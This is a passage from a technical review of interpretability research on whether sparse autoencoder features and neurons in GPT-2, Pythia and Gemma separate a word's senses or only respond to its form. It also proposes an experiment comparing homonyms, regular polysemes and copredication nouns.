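The word itself affects SAE features as well as neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa counted a feature as active on a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called it sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activation differed between them by less than half a standard deviation. At layer 8 of GPT-2, a typical word had about 19 active features, of which about three were sense-blind. Across the layers they tested in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of active features were sense-blind.

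Quadrupling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary made little difference. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) suggests a possible reason. Common words and phrases appear in training far more often than anything else, so an SAE reduces its error most by learning to reconstruct them. Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in public GPT-2 SAEs responded strongly to fewer tokens as the SAEs got larger. The extra features can therefore represent particular words instead of particular senses.

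The 18–36% figure probably includes several kinds of feature. A feature for the word *bank* would be sense-blind, but so would a feature for nouns or for words at the start of a sentence. The last two represent something that both senses have in common, not the spelling of *bank* or a mixture of two concepts.

According to its automated label, feature 5132 in a public GPT-2 SAE responds to words that intensify a description of how loud or large something is. But 47.5% of all inputs activate it, and Ait Hou and Hwa found that it doesn't distinguish between the senses of 232 different words, including *foot*, *church*, *dance* and *cell*. They conclude that it encodes word form. They are right that the label is wrong, but a feature that responds to 232 different forms can't be identifying any one of them.

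Feature 5132 may belong to a class of features that are active much of the time for other reasons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies some that promote or suppress next words beginning with a certain letter. Those are common only in a model's final layer, so feature 5132, at layer 8 of 12, is probably something else. Arora and colleagues found similar cases in word embeddings, where about 100 of their 2,000 atoms either were used for many words or had no words close to them. To find out what feature 5132 does, researchers would have to change its activation and see how the model's predictions change.

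### How many features stand for words?

Estimates of how many features are tied to a single token or word vary widely, even within the same family of SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the features in a public GPT-2 SAE mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted only features that respond far more strongly to one complete word and its variants than to anything else. In the same family of SAEs, only 364 of about 295,000 features met this standard, and 91% of those were in the first layer.

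Much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions. A feature that helps to reconstruct *bank*, *loan* and *credit* could count under Dooms and Wilhelm's definition but not under Cho and colleagues'. The lower estimate covers features that clearly stand for one word, while the higher one includes features whose activity depends mostly on which word is present.

Features that clearly point towards a single token do affect the model's output. Cho and colleagues used a different method to find such features in several models, and deleted them one at a time. In 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer, deleting a feature made the model significantly less likely to predict that feature's token. How much this mattered depended on who had trained the SAE. With one family of SAEs, the token returned to roughly its original rank 96–98% of the time, because other features made up for the loss.

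Dooms and Wilhelm propose separating the word from the rest of the reconstruction. They give each token *t* its own fixed vector, *l*ₜ, and let the SAE's features supply only what remains:

$$\hat{x}=b+l_t+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The fixed vector for *bank* is the same in every sentence, so training favors features that represent what the context adds over features that repeat that information. With this change, fewer than 5% of features activated on any single token by itself. The SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. In a small blind comparison, the features also seemed to represent more complex patterns. No one has reported how such an SAE performs on PS-Eval.

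### Are sense-blind neurons doing anything?

Ait Hou and Hwa also sorted individual neurons by how differently they responded to a word's two senses. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in most layers were strongly selective. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on groups of neurons from GPT-2, to identify either the sense or the word:

| Group | Accuracy at identifying the sense | Accuracy at identifying the word |
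|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective neurons | 91% | about 85% |
| Random neurons | 69% | about 85% |
| Sense-blind neurons | 42% | about 85% |

The first and last rows partly follow from how the researchers chose the groups. The 69% for random neurons is more informative, because it suggests that information about senses isn't confined to a few specialized neurons. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous words, a classifier was right 84% of the time using only sense-blind neurons and 90% using selective ones. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing the more common sense. But neurons that hardly distinguish two senses individually may still do so together, which a researcher inspecting them one by one would miss.

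To test what the neurons do, the researchers replaced their activations with average values and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group:

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
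| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The sense-B neurons have a clear and specific effect. The effect of the sense-A neurons is less convincing, because replacing random neurons changed the score slightly more, in the opposite direction. The results were more consistent for the model's accuracy on words that depend on the sense, which fell by 8 percentage points without the selective neurons and by less than 1 without the blind ones.

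These results support Ait Hou and Hwa's main claim that some apparent mixtures of concepts are really responses to a word, but they don't explain away most polysemantic neurons. When the researchers corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for word form, only 6.5–10.4% of the neurons it had flagged changed category. The researchers call this estimate conservative, but a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would still need another explanation.

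### SAE features compared with raw neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues also compared SAEs with neurons, though for broader concepts than word senses, such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions. Their separability score measures how little a unit's activations for one concept overlap with its activations for the others. For *k* concepts, let *p*ᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept *i*, and *p̄* the average of those distributions. Writing *H* for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is:

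$$D=\sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p)-\frac1k\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every concept and 1 if its activations never overlap. The averages for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Concepts | Raw neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
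| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of named entity | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

SAE features do better than neurons on all five sets of concepts, but the score favours them because a unit that fires for only one of the concepts automatically gets 1. SAE features are usually inactive, so they meet this condition much more easily than neurons do.

Separability also isn't quite the same as monosemanticity. A unit that always activated at 10 on cats and 20 on cars would score 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a unit with clearly separate activations may still count as monosemantic. By Zhang and Wang's definition, this would plainly be two concepts sharing a unit.

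Their attempts to remove a concept from the model suggest that many units are like this. They designed a method that dampens units only at strengths typical of the target concept, and with it SAE features gave more precise results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the units off completely, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. For parts of speech in Gemma, switching off the features for one class damaged the others just as much, which should not have happened if each feature stood for a single part of speech.

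None of this shows whether SAEs separate the senses of a word. *Ball* is a noun whether it means a dance or a football, so a feature could separate nouns from verbs perfectly and still not distinguish the two senses.

### Is a word form a concept?

Suppose a feature fires whenever *bank* appears, whether the sentence is about lenders or rivers, and on nothing else. A researcher who wants features for meanings will call it polysemantic, while one who accepts "the word *bank*" as a concept will call it monosemantic. No measurement will settle the disagreement, because they can agree about every activation.

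Studies differ, often implicitly, on whether a feature that fires on *bank* in both its financial and river senses counts as monosemantic. PS-Eval penalises such a feature if it is the strongest one for both senses. Cho and colleagues would consider it a model case, since they treat features for single words as the clearest examples of monosemanticity. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a census that would leave it out, along with any other feature whose typical activations can be explained by a spelling or a fixed phrase.

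Counting a feature's functions gives a good reason to accept word-form features as monosemantic. A model needs information about which word is in its input to repeat it, spell it, rhyme it or continue *ball* as *balloons*. A feature that supplies this information has one function, even if the word has unrelated meanings. It can also count as monosemantic in Zhang and Wang's framework, as long as the researcher includes word forms in the set of concepts, C.

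But a feature for a word's form can't replace a feature for one of its meanings. Suppressing the *bank* feature would do little to stop a model from discussing lenders. The model could still write about loans, and might lose its ability to mention riverbanks. Ait Hou and Hwa found a milder version of this problem when they edited facts in a model. Edits that avoided sense-blind neurons were slightly more selective than ordinary ones, scoring 0.540 compared with 0.519. Anyone who calls a feature monosemantic should therefore specify whether it is monosemantic for a form or for a meaning.

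### The missing experiment

These studies provide much less evidence about related senses than about unrelated ones. Ait Hou and Hwa chose pairs of senses that are far apart in WordNet's hierarchy. They also removed 31 common verbs, such as *get* and *take*, because they considered the differences between these verbs' senses more grammatical than semantic. Linguists find words like these especially hard to divide into senses. Some regular polysemy may have remained, since WordNet lists the bird *chicken* under animals and the meat under foods, which are far apart. *Church*, which can mean a building or an institution, was also among the words. But the researchers didn't report such cases separately from homonyms.

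Scott and colleagues separated homonyms from related senses, but they didn't use SAEs, and *mouse* and *cloud* don't follow a pattern like using an animal's name for its meat. The missing experiment would compare three groups of words in the same model and SAE: homonyms such as *bank*, regular polysemes such as *chicken* and *lamb*, and nouns that allow copredication, such as *book* and *school*. It would also need words like *aunt*, which has one general sense, to show how much features change when the context changes but the sense doesn't.

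The researchers would have to match the groups for how common the words are and how much their contexts differ. Otherwise, *bank* might seem to have more distinct senses than *chicken* only because finance and rivers have less in common than farms and kitchens. The clues to each sense should come before the word. And instead of comparing one top feature, the researchers should sort all the active features by where else they fire:

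| For *chicken*, the feature fires on | What it probably represents |
|---|---|
| The word *chicken* in both senses, but not *hen* | The word form |
| *Chicken* in both senses, and *hen* | The kind of animal |
| Chicken as meat, but not lamb as meat | One sense of one word |
| Chicken, lamb and rabbit as meat | A food sense that several words share |
| Most words | Something unrelated to the ambiguity |

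An SAE doesn't do this sorting by itself. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) objects that an SAE's dictionary is a flat list, which shows little about how the features are related. Researchers have to compare several words to find that the same food feature recurs across them.

Researchers could then delete features and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. If the model stores each sense separately, deleting the feature for chicken meat should affect its predictions on chicken recipes but not on lamb recipes. If it uses a shared food feature, deleting that feature should affect both. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds and dictionary sizes would show whether the result depends on the model or on the SAE.

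Copredication needs a slightly different test, which looks at the words after the noun. In "the book is interesting but weighs two kilos", the researchers could check whether features for the text are still active at *weighs*, which describes the physical object. Ortega Andrés and Vicente's account of copredication in people suggests that they should be, since choosing one aspect of a book doesn't suppress the others. With *bank*, features for the lender should be much weaker once the sentence reaches a word that fits only a riverside.
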